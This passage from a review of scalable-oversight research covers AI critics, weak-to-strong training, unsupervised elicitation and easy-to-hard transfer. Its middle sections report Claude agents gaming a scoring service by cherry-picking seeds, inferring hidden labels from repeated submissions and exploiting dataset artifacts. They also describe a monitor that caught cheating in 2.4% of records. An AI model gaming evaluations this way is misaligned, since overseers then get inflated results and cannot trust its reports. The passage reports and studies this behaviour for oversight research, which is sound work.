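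The critics first chose which ideas to test. Gemini proposed 16 ideas at a time, and the agent tested only the one the critic rated most likely to help. With the same number of real experiments, the average score on a set of machine-learning tasks rose from 38.8 without a critic to 41.5 with the smaller critic. Nearly half of that gain came from language-model tasks, where the same model without critic training did just as well. On the 20 tasks left out of the critics' training, the average rose from 30.4 to 34.2.

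Bai and colleagues then used the critics to train the model that proposes ideas. A critic judged each idea 16 times. If at least 13 verdicts agreed, the majority verdict set the reward. Otherwise, a real experiment set it. Only 36.3% of ideas needed an experiment, so a budget of 10,000 experiments lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40.

| Policy | Every idea tested | Only doubtful ideas tested |
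|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 19.6 | 25.2 |
| 35 billion parameters | 19.3 | 24.6 |

The comparison holds the number of experiments constant, so the critic's policy got 2.75 times as much training. It doesn't show that a critic's verdict is as good a reward as a real result, and it leaves out the resources used to run the critic. The critics had also learned from experiments on the same training tasks, an advantage they wouldn't have on a new kind of problem.

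In a smaller test, the critic supplied all the rewards, with no experiments during training. The policy's performance on two selected tasks generally improved over 160 steps. This is encouraging, since policies trained against a fixed judge often learn to exploit its errors, but two tasks are too few to show that this critic would remain reliable.

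## How much ground truth enters weak-to-strong training?

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and never sees the correct ones. Ground truth can still enter the experiments through training the weak model, choosing when to stop training the strong one, and deciding which method worked best. In the original study, using the true labels to choose when to stop raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks by about 15 points. In a 2026 study, AI agents that could check their scores an unlimited number of times reached a PGR of 97%, but it is unclear how much this result depended on access to the scores.

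| Experiment | Weak supervisor had | Student had | Use of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | True labels for half the data | Weak labels for the other half | Training signal for the supervisor; yardstick; helped develop the methods |
| Open-model replication; partly pretrained students | True labels for separate examples | Weak labels | Training signal for the supervisor; yardstick |
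| Unfamiliar images | True labels for ordinary images | Weak labels for distorted images | Training signal for the supervisor; yardstick |
| Filtered labels | Question | Weak labels that a filter trusted | Training signal for the filter, from a related dataset; yardstick |
| Automated research | True labels for separate examples | Weak labels | Training signal for the supervisor; yardstick that agents could consult without limit |
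| Automated safety fixes | No supervisor | Training data chosen by agents | Yardstick; agents saw their scores on some benchmarks |

### Three training runs

Burns and colleagues designed the experiment at OpenAI in 2023. A small model stands in for human supervisors and a large one for a model more capable than they are:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels for half of a dataset. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions for the other half are the weak labels.
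2. They fine-tuned the large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels.

The first run sets the floor for the PGR and the third sets the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0%. Burns and colleagues hoped for a higher PGR because the student may already be able to do the task from pretraining, its earlier training on huge amounts of text. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some ability to detect whether a program does what the user asked. The weak labels then only need to specify the task.

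The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about 10 million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The models were given three kinds of task: answering true-or-false questions from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, science and common sense; finding the best next move in chess puzzles; and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people had preferred, as a reward model does.

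| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Chat preferences | About 10%, rarely over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations |

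These models are old, but most later work uses the same three runs. The preference result was the most worrying, because reward models are the item on this list that developers rely on to train chatbots.

The confidence loss encourages the student to trust its own verdict when it disagrees with the supervisor. It replaces the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − *α*) × weak label + *α* × student's own verdict

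For the largest students, *α* rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor then gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student predicts that it is true, the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100%, or 82.5%. Training therefore pushes the student toward "true" even though the supervisor rated the statement as probably false. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

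The loss benefited from a little ground truth. It counts the student's verdict as "true" for exactly half of the examples in each batch. This rule is good only because Burns and colleagues used the true labels to balance the datasets. They report that it made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few. On unbalanced data, a developer would have to estimate the proportion of "true" examples from the weak labels.

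### Choosing when to stop

A student often improves at first and then gets worse as it learns the supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the decline could start before the student had seen every example once.

On language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when the student agreed most with held-out weak labels. Stopping by the weak labels therefore gained only about a third of the available improvement. On chat preferences, stopping by the true labels added around 5 points.

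Burns and colleagues call it cheating to use the true labels to decide when to stop training, and they report results from doing so only to show how much the student was losing. They used the weak labels to decide when to stop for their main language results, and didn't stop early at all in the chess and preference runs. The confidence loss also reduced the advantage of stopping by true labels instead of weak ones, from about 15 points to about 5 when the models differed greatly in size.

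Theory suggests that the student's accuracy depends on when training stops. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited data should end up copying its supervisor exactly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with plenty of data, the student at some point gives the true label for every training example, including those the supervisor got wrong. When this happens depends on properties of the data that a developer may not know.

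*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports a more negative result. In its statistical framework, training a model briefly on weak labels doesn't lead to the right answer even as the data grows, because the model's earlier training data and the weak labels have different biases, and mixing them generally doesn't cancel either.

It is harder to keep ground truth out of the choice of method than out of the choice of stopping point. Burns and colleagues say they checked results against ground truth many times while developing their methods, but they held out the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language tasks. A method that worked only because they had fitted it to the other tasks would probably have failed in those held-out cases.

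An independent replication by the research group EleutherAI also supports the basic result. The group used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and used only the weak labels to decide when to stop training. The PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models' scores left room for a difference. The extra methods were less successful. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but its average benefit wasn't statistically significant. This is consistent with the earlier result, since Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit for models of about this size.

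Because the results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI concludes more generally that even if a student has generalised correctly, someone has to verify it using a better source of truth than the supervisor.

### How the supervisor learned the task

The original supervisor learned from true labels for the same kind of examples it later labeled. Its mistakes came from limited ability. People who supervise a very capable model might also face unfamiliar material, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new type of machine.

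*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with images. The supervisor learned from ordinary photographs and labelled distorted ones. The student performed worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion, so the PGR was negative for those.

The proposed remedy is to use several supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each one, beginning with examples on which they all agree. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although its training data contained no information about which one that was. On unfamiliar data, the method beat the best alternatives by more than 30%. But the supervisors were mostly copies of one model trained from different random starting points, and the method has no obvious protection against a mistake they all make.

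Another approach is to discard the weak labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether the supervisor's answer was correct. The student learned only from the answers the network rated most likely to be correct. Across eight pairings of supervisor and student on multiple-choice questions, five students were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on the same number of true labels, one did better, and two did worse.

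Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filter on true labels from a different dataset. They used MMLU, the exam questions from the first sandwiching experiment, and applied the filter to other questions on science and common sense. They argue that labels like these are plentiful for well-studied subjects. That is a fair assumption for many uses, but ground truth still helped choose the training data. The filter also became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

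The filter mattered much less in mathematics. With filtered labels, an 8-billion-parameter student went from 18.9% to 26.6% on competition problems, close to the 27.4% it reached with true labels. But it still reached 26.0% with unfiltered labels, even though the supervisor could solve only about 4% of the test problems.

### What the student already knew

Burns and colleagues were also concerned that their student models had already been trained on the answers, a problem they call pretraining leakage. The pretraining text very likely included simple science questions like those in one of the language datasets, along with correct answers written by people. The weak labels might then do little more than bring out what the student had already learned from that text. A future model might have knowledge that no person has written down, and that knowledge could be harder to bring out.

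Results from the largest models gave some grounds for this concern. On many language tasks, showing these models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them on true labels, so the knowledge they needed was evidently easy to elicit.

To rule out leakage, Burns and colleagues ran a separate test with image models pretrained without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which identified 56.6% of images correctly. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. Leaked labels therefore can't fully explain weak-to-strong generalisation. But the test used ordinary photographs, so it can't show how much leakage contributed to the language results.

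In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when in pretraining a model becomes able to outperform its weak supervisor. They trained 154 saved versions of one model and 317 of another, taken from different points in pretraining, on weak labels for judging whether responses were helpful or harmless. The earliest versions did not outperform the supervisor, but later ones did, and their accuracy then levelled off.

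Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes weak-to-strong generalisation possible by giving the student a representation of the task strong enough to withstand wrong labels. Their results are also consistent with leakage, because a model that has read more text has both learned more useful concepts and seen more human judgments about what is helpful.

Prior knowledge can also make the PGR misleading when the supervisor's score is the floor. The accuracies in this table come from multiple-choice tasks in which Uzunoğlu and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model supervise a 13-billion-parameter one. They use the untrained student as the floor instead. The middle column is calculated from their figures.

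| | Accuracy | PGR with supervisor as floor | PGR with untrained student as floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 43.1% | 0% | – |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 81% | 0% |
| Student, weak labels | 74.7% | 83% | 12% |
| Student, filtered weak labels | 80.9% | 99% | 96% |
| Student, true labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

By the original definition, training on unfiltered weak labels raised the student's PGR only from 81% to 83%. The problem also affects the original study, where some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse after fine-tuning than before it. Any weak-to-strong result should therefore come with the untrained student's score.

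The opposite problem may become more serious as models improve. Burns and colleagues found that larger students were worse at copying their supervisors' mistakes, which helped the students. Future models will have been trained on vast amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes. Such a model could learn to give its supervisors' answer even when it could give a better one.

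### Letting AI agents look for a better method

Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported an attempt to automate this research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student with labels from a supervisor an eighth of its size. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had done worst.

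Each agent had its own sandbox, a rough research direction and a forum for sharing findings and code with the other agents. Wen and colleagues removed all the true labels for the training and test examples from the sandboxes. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a remote service, which compared them with the hidden labels and returned the PGR. Agents could do this any number of times.

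Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including training on weak labels and training a critic to help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents were free to invent methods, whereas the researchers were tuning existing ones, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would have done at the same task.

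Most of the agents' ideas were fairly simple. These are five that Wen and colleagues describe:

| Idea | PGR |
|---|---|
| Favour examples where the weak label agrees with a pattern in the student's activations, then reward the student for consistent answers when the two responses swap places | 93% |
| Estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, and correct it using the student's own guess | 78% |
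| Keep the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit how the student itself groups them | 75% |
| Start with the examples the supervisor is most confident about, then add the rest | 68% |
| Trust the labels less on examples the student is slow to learn | 62% |

None of these methods uses a true label when it runs. Like the confidence loss, most of them let the student's existing knowledge override a doubtful weak label. The agents used ground truth to decide which ideas to keep.

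### How the scores gave away the truth

Each score that depends on hidden labels reveals a very small amount of information about them, but the agents could request any number of scores.

The simplest way to benefit was to exploit luck. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same method scores slightly differently each time. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the version that scored best. In an extreme case, an agent used that version to train the next one and repeated the process. If chance typically moves a method's PGR by about 5 points, the best of 100 runs would score about 12.5 points above the method's average. Any part of that gain that came from luck with the particular test examples would disappear on new ones.

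Agents also worked out some of the hidden labels by comparing the scores of different submissions. They did this for the examples they were least sure about, where a correct label would help most. Removing the answer key from the sandbox didn't prevent this, because the scoring service still used it to score their submissions.

Other tricks relied on how Wen and colleagues had built the datasets. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so an agent could ignore the supervisor. In coding, agents learned to tell which model had written a program, and some models' programs were correct more often than others'. Agents also ran the programs against their own tests, which turned a task about weak supervision into one about environment feedback. Because of these problems, Wen and colleagues used only the chat task for the main search and the other two to check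 whether the resulting methods transferred.

The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

Disqualification works for deliberate cheating but can't remove the effect of ordinary selection. For 800 hours, the agents pursued ideas that scored well and dropped those that didn't. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data that researchers use to choose between methods. Scores on such data tend to be too high even when nobody cheats.

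### Why limits and harder tests didn't help

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of research. With any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks.

A limit that strict would also slow down honest research. The agents needed scores to learn which ideas worked, just as the coding agents in *ImpossibleBench* needed test results to fix their programs.

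The usual test for shortcuts is to use examples from a different source. Wen and colleagues did this for each task, for example by including harder programming problems than those used in training. But in mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on these examples too. A shortcut still works if the new examples share the pattern it exploits. For instance, if the most common answer is usually right on both ordinary and harder problems, testing on harder problems won't reveal that an agent relies on it.

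The examples from other sources also contributed to the agents' scores, so the agents were selecting methods that did well on those examples. Wen and colleagues now recommend testing the final methods on entirely new datasets and letting agents work with several datasets during the search.

### Did the 97% carry over?

They ran such a test by applying two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding. They allowed themselves to adjust the methods' settings but not to add or remove steps.

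| Task | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94% | 75% |
| Coding | 47% | Made results worse |

The 94% is the strongest evidence that the agents made a real improvement. Scores on chat responses contain no information about which math solutions are correct, so neither luck nor labels recovered on the chat task can explain it. On coding, the best method recovered only half as much of the gap as on the other tasks, but that was still about double the best human-tuned result. The second method relied heavily on the student's own guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

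If the researchers chose settings based on scores on the new tasks, that could have let in a little more ground truth. All three tasks asked for a choice between two labels, so the test gives no evidence about longer or more open-ended work.

Anthropic then tried one of the ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and a dataset about which responses people found more helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method. But the technical report identifies it as the method that estimates and corrects wrong labels, which had a PGR of 78%, so the trial didn't test the method that reached 97%.

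Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get a clear enough signal from the large model, since they only had it choose between A and B without reasoning first. They may be right, and trying one method once is a weak test. But the explanation also fits their broader finding that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. The 97% is a selected score for one dataset and one pair of small models. The mathematics result suggests that much of it was real, but the coding result and the production trial give little reason to expect a similar score elsewhere.

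### Keeping some tests back

In Anthropic's next study, from August 2026, the agents looked for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents received scores on some public benchmarks, while Anthropic withheld others until the end. The best methods also worked on the withheld benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search.

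This is better evidence than the 97%, because the agents couldn't select methods by their scores on tests they never saw. The comparison with people is less informative, and Anthropic advises against treating it as direct. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while methods from six experienced researchers closed 20%. But in one run the agents made more than 150 attempts and saw a score for each, while the researchers couldn't revise their methods after submitting them.

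An AI monitor checked about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. The monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed tricks that the model doesn't classify as cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because the model's reasoning still tends to mention them.

In the technical report, Anthropic argues that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because methods are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. This reliance on a benchmark is also the main limit of the research as a model for oversight. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too recent for anyone to have built a benchmark, and agents working on those would have no score to work from.

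## Can labels on easy tasks, or no labels at all, serve for hard ones?

Both approaches sometimes work, but most of the good results come from benchmarks with balanced sets of clear questions. On these, models can label their own training data almost as well as an answer key. They do worse when some other feature of the data stands out more than the truth does, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't notice the problem. Labels on easy tasks can help with harder ones, but the benefit tends to shrink as the gap in difficulty grows.

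| Experiment | Training labels | Other information | Use of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Coherence Maximization | The model's own | Rules about which labels can go together | Yardstick; built the rules for one task |
| Planted opinions | None | Activations for both answers to each question | Yardstick; decided which side of the probe meant "true" |
| Simple prompting | Random, or the model's own | The same rules; equal numbers of "true" and "false" | Yardstick; built the rules for one task |
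| Three challenges | None, the model's own, or labels for number comparisons | Activations or prompts | Yardstick; training signal on the easy task; set up the probes |
| Training by difficulty | True labels at one level of difficulty | Question | Training signal; yardstick; defined difficulty |
| Truth probes | True labels for one kind of statement | Activations | Training signal; yardstick |

### Two ways around the missing labels

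In easy-to-hard generalisation, developers train a model on tasks that people can label correctly, such as school algebra, and rely on what it learns to carry over to tasks that people can't, which may include checking research proofs. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels. It assumes that the model can already tell right answers from wrong ones and tries to draw out that ability, usually by looking for answers that are consistent with each other. Both differ from weak-to-strong training, which uses faulty labels for the hard task itself.

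### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), developed mainly at Anthropic. It labels a set of claims as true or false and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It looks for the labels with the highest score, where

score = *α* × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

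Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label given the rest. The constant *α* sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Suppose one claim is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another is that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. If both are labelled true, they express a single idea, so the model can predict one label from the other. If only one is labelled true, the combination is harder to predict. Labelling every claim true would also be very predictable, so the score penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct.

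The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds likeliest given the other labels.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations for the two claims and keep the best one.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, keep it with a probability that is smaller for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.
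5. Repeat, then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

The search can correct its early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. For the last task, the reference labels came from one human annotator per example, and the test used the majority vote of four annotators.

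| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

Training on ICM's labels also worked as well as training on the answer key for guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. Both gave about 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. Unsupervised elicitation is meant for tasks like this, where human labels would have held the model back.

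In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a reward model and then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet against it. The assistant did as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. These scores came from another reward model, so they don't measure correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues tested the Sonnet reward models themselves, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained with ICM.

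ICM can't find a preference that isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. The original algorithm also needs all the labelled examples to fit in the model's input, so to train the assistant they used a variant based on fine-tuning. Their summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, adds that people still have to describe the task, because the method gives them limited control over the resulting model.

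All of this depends on which answers the model already assigns high probability. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that ICM, debate and several related methods all favour answers that have high probability as a set under the pretrained model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning that rewards a model for confidence or for agreeing with itself. If a model gives the same answer 60% of the time, such training pushes it toward giving that answer 100% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. In the paper's experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method of this kind, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the model than on the details of the method.

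### When something else fits just as well

Consistency doesn't single out the truth. About a year before their work on MONA, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed this for an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS adds "yes" and then "no" to each question and records the model's activations for both versions. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to give the two versions probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ that minimise

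(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, as they should. The second is zero when the probe assigns one of them a probability of 0.

But any yes/no property of the question can meet both conditions. For example, a probe could output *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0 if the question mentions a banana, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms are then zero, so this probe scores as well as one that detects the truth perfectly. What is most prominent in the activations determines which probe training finds.

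In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether film reviews were positive or negative. They also told the model that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. Unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained on the correct labels still worked well, so the activations contained the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the unsupervised probes may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks" matched the answer at the end, rather than representing Alice's beliefs.

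Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have similar problems, because representing what other people believe is useful for a language model. In a forum post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues put the chance that CCS would directly help with alignment at under 5%, and the chance that other consistency-based methods wouldn't directly help either at about 70%.

In Wen and colleagues' tests on ordinary benchmarks, ICM was 10 to 28 points more accurate than CCS, even though they used the answer key to choose the best layer and direction for CCS. But the objection still applies to ICM, since labels that match Alice's opinion are also easy to predict from one another.

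### How a benchmark supplies the truth

A benchmark can make the right answer easy to find even without labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), found that very simple methods did nearly as well as correct labels on the tasks that Wen and colleagues had used. One method puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Another, called bootstrapping, uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next. The table shows how much of the gap between no labels and correct labels each method closed.

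| Method | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping, with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, so they can only show the model what kind of task it faces and how to answer. Closing most of the gap on these benchmarks is therefore a weak test. The results also held only for training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by another 10 points or so, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance.

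Shrivastava and colleagues call these conditions idealised, and several of the benefits come from decisions the experimenters made with access to the correct answers.

Like the confidence loss in weak-to-strong training, bootstrapping relies on balanced data, because it puts equal numbers of "true" and "false" predictions in its prompts. Suppose a developer wants to find the malicious commands in a set of 500, and there are only 5. A prompt with 64 commands labeled malicious would have to include at least 59 harmless ones.

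Every claim in these benchmarks has a definite answer. Each problem in the mathematics test set also comes with exactly one right and one wrong solution, so a model can find the right one by ruling out the wrong one. In real use, both solutions might be wrong.

**The prompt names the property.** It asks whether a claim is true, or which response is more helpful and harmless, and the model has already learned fairly well what these words mean. The sun poems show what happens when the prompt doesn't identify the property. The wording matters too. Farquhar and colleagues improved their probes' accuracy on common misconceptions by telling the model to take each question literally, but without labels they couldn't have known which wording was better.

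The misconceptions benchmark has a more direct leak. Shrivastava and colleagues report that its consistency rules came from the true labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. Four of the proposed answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, are wrong according to the key, so the rules require all four to have the same label. A model that recognises London as a capital can then reject Saint Petersburg without knowing anything about it. This probably makes ICM's 90.9% on the benchmark too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

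Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one run, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. Knowing to stop at the peak would have required the ground-truth labels.

Constructing the training data carefully can also prevent leaks. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balanced the training labels so that the answer alone gave no hint of whether it was correct. A probe therefore can't succeed just by recognising what correct answers usually look like.

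### Three harder tests

Most of the same team then removed the ideal conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They tested Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained. The methods included bootstrapping, CCS, and a probe based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it needs much less compute and produces similarly accurate labels. For easy-to-hard generalisation, they trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

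| Challenge | Material | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| A feature more salient than truth | Pairs of mathematics solutions | A professor's random opinion, extra punctuation or a change of tense |
| | Political statements | Political leaning, when the prompt asks about accuracy |
| | Comments on news sites | Toxicity, when the prompt asks about sexual content |
| Unbalanced training set | Mathematics solutions | Anywhere from 0% to 100% correct |
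| | Sequences of computer commands | 50%, 99% or 100% safe |
| No answer the model can reach | Mathematics solutions mixed with political opinions | The opinions are neither true nor false |

When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of the answers, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On the political statements, nearly every method tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy, even though the prompt specified accuracy. Naming a property in the prompt therefore doesn't ensure that a method tracks it if another property is more salient to the model.

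**Unbalanced training sets.** In mathematics, CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong. The second result surprised Canavan and colleagues because both methods subtract the average activation for "yes" and for "no" separately. If every solution is wrong, "yes" is always false and "no" is always true, so the subtraction should remove the difference between true and false.

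The command sequences were harder. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUC above 75% for ranking safe sequences above malicious ones. The probe trained on number comparisons doesn't use this training set, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. The probe's AUC was 87% with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

In this dataset, a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none of the commands in the malicious ones, so a method could do well by recognising that model's style. This possible shortcut makes the poor results more striking.

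**Questions with no answer.** A good method should score correct solutions high, wrong ones low and political opinions in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores)

where the denominator gives the two kinds of question equal weight. If a method scores both kinds in the same way, the result is 50%. If it gives every opinion the same middling score, the result is close to 100%. No method without labels for these questions reached 60%, although some had an AUC above 80% on the mathematics. In their blog version, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal opinions as correct.

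They also tried two remedies. One trains a single probe on both the CCS objective and the easy labels, in the hope that the labels will rule out irrelevant features. The other combines up to 256 probes, in the hope that some will track the truth. A third version uses both ideas by giving more weight to the probes that do best on the easy task. These methods helped in places, but none was reliable across all three challenges. Combinations of PCA probes, for example, avoided the political-leaning trap but not the toxicity one.

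Even these tests used true labels to give the methods two advantages that a developer without labels would not have. Canavan and colleagues read activations from the layer where CCS worked best on the ordinary mathematics set. They also used the true labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true", which turns an AUC of 30% into one of 70%.

Canavan and colleagues didn't try fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. Comparing numbers is also very different from judging political claims, so labels for a more similar easy task might have transferred better, although adding other simple datasets made little difference in a preliminary test.

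### How far do easy labels carry?

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports the best-known positive result. It used seven measures of hardness and found that models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. In an example from Ai2's blog post about the study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data*, ten high-school examples in the prompt worked as well as ten college examples on college-level science and mathematics.

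This may mean that the easy examples taught the model something that carried over to hard ones. But they may have done little more than show the model what the task was, which examples with random labels can also do. In that case, hard labels would have no advantage over easy ones because neither would have taught the model much.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They defined difficulty by how thousands of models had done on each question, using a formula from educational testing:

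probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *β* is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question that matches its ability and a 27% chance if the question is one unit harder. Kordi and colleagues sorted six benchmarks into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

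Training helped most at neighbouring difficulty levels. As the gap grew, the benefit shrank, and fine-tuning sometimes lowered accuracy. The pattern was similar for models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, but these are small by current standards. Some levels had fewer than 80 questions, which may be too few to teach a model much.

The two studies partly disagree because they mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that school grade, question length and similar measures had little connection with how difficult questions were for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another. A set of questions that people call hard may therefore contain many that are easy for a model. But calculating the model-based measure requires the correct answers, so a developer without them couldn't tell how far the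 hard tasks were from the labelled ones.

The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) treated problems with larger planning graphs as the hard ones. Training on small graphs helped with larger ones under every method except ordinary fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best. Transfer was close to zero or negative when the same kind of procedure appeared in a different form.

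Probes trained to recognise true statements have similar limits. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, defined hardness as the number of operations needed to check a statement. Probes worked well for recalled facts but became unreliable when the model had to count or calculate. In the model's early layers, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" failed even on negation, getting nearly every statement with "not" backwards. Probes from the middle layers didn't have this problem, but a developer who had tested only on simple statements would have had no reason to prefer them.

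A change in the reason for a falsehood can matter as much as a change in difficulty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Transfer was better in models before chat training, so chat training may make these lies harder to detect.

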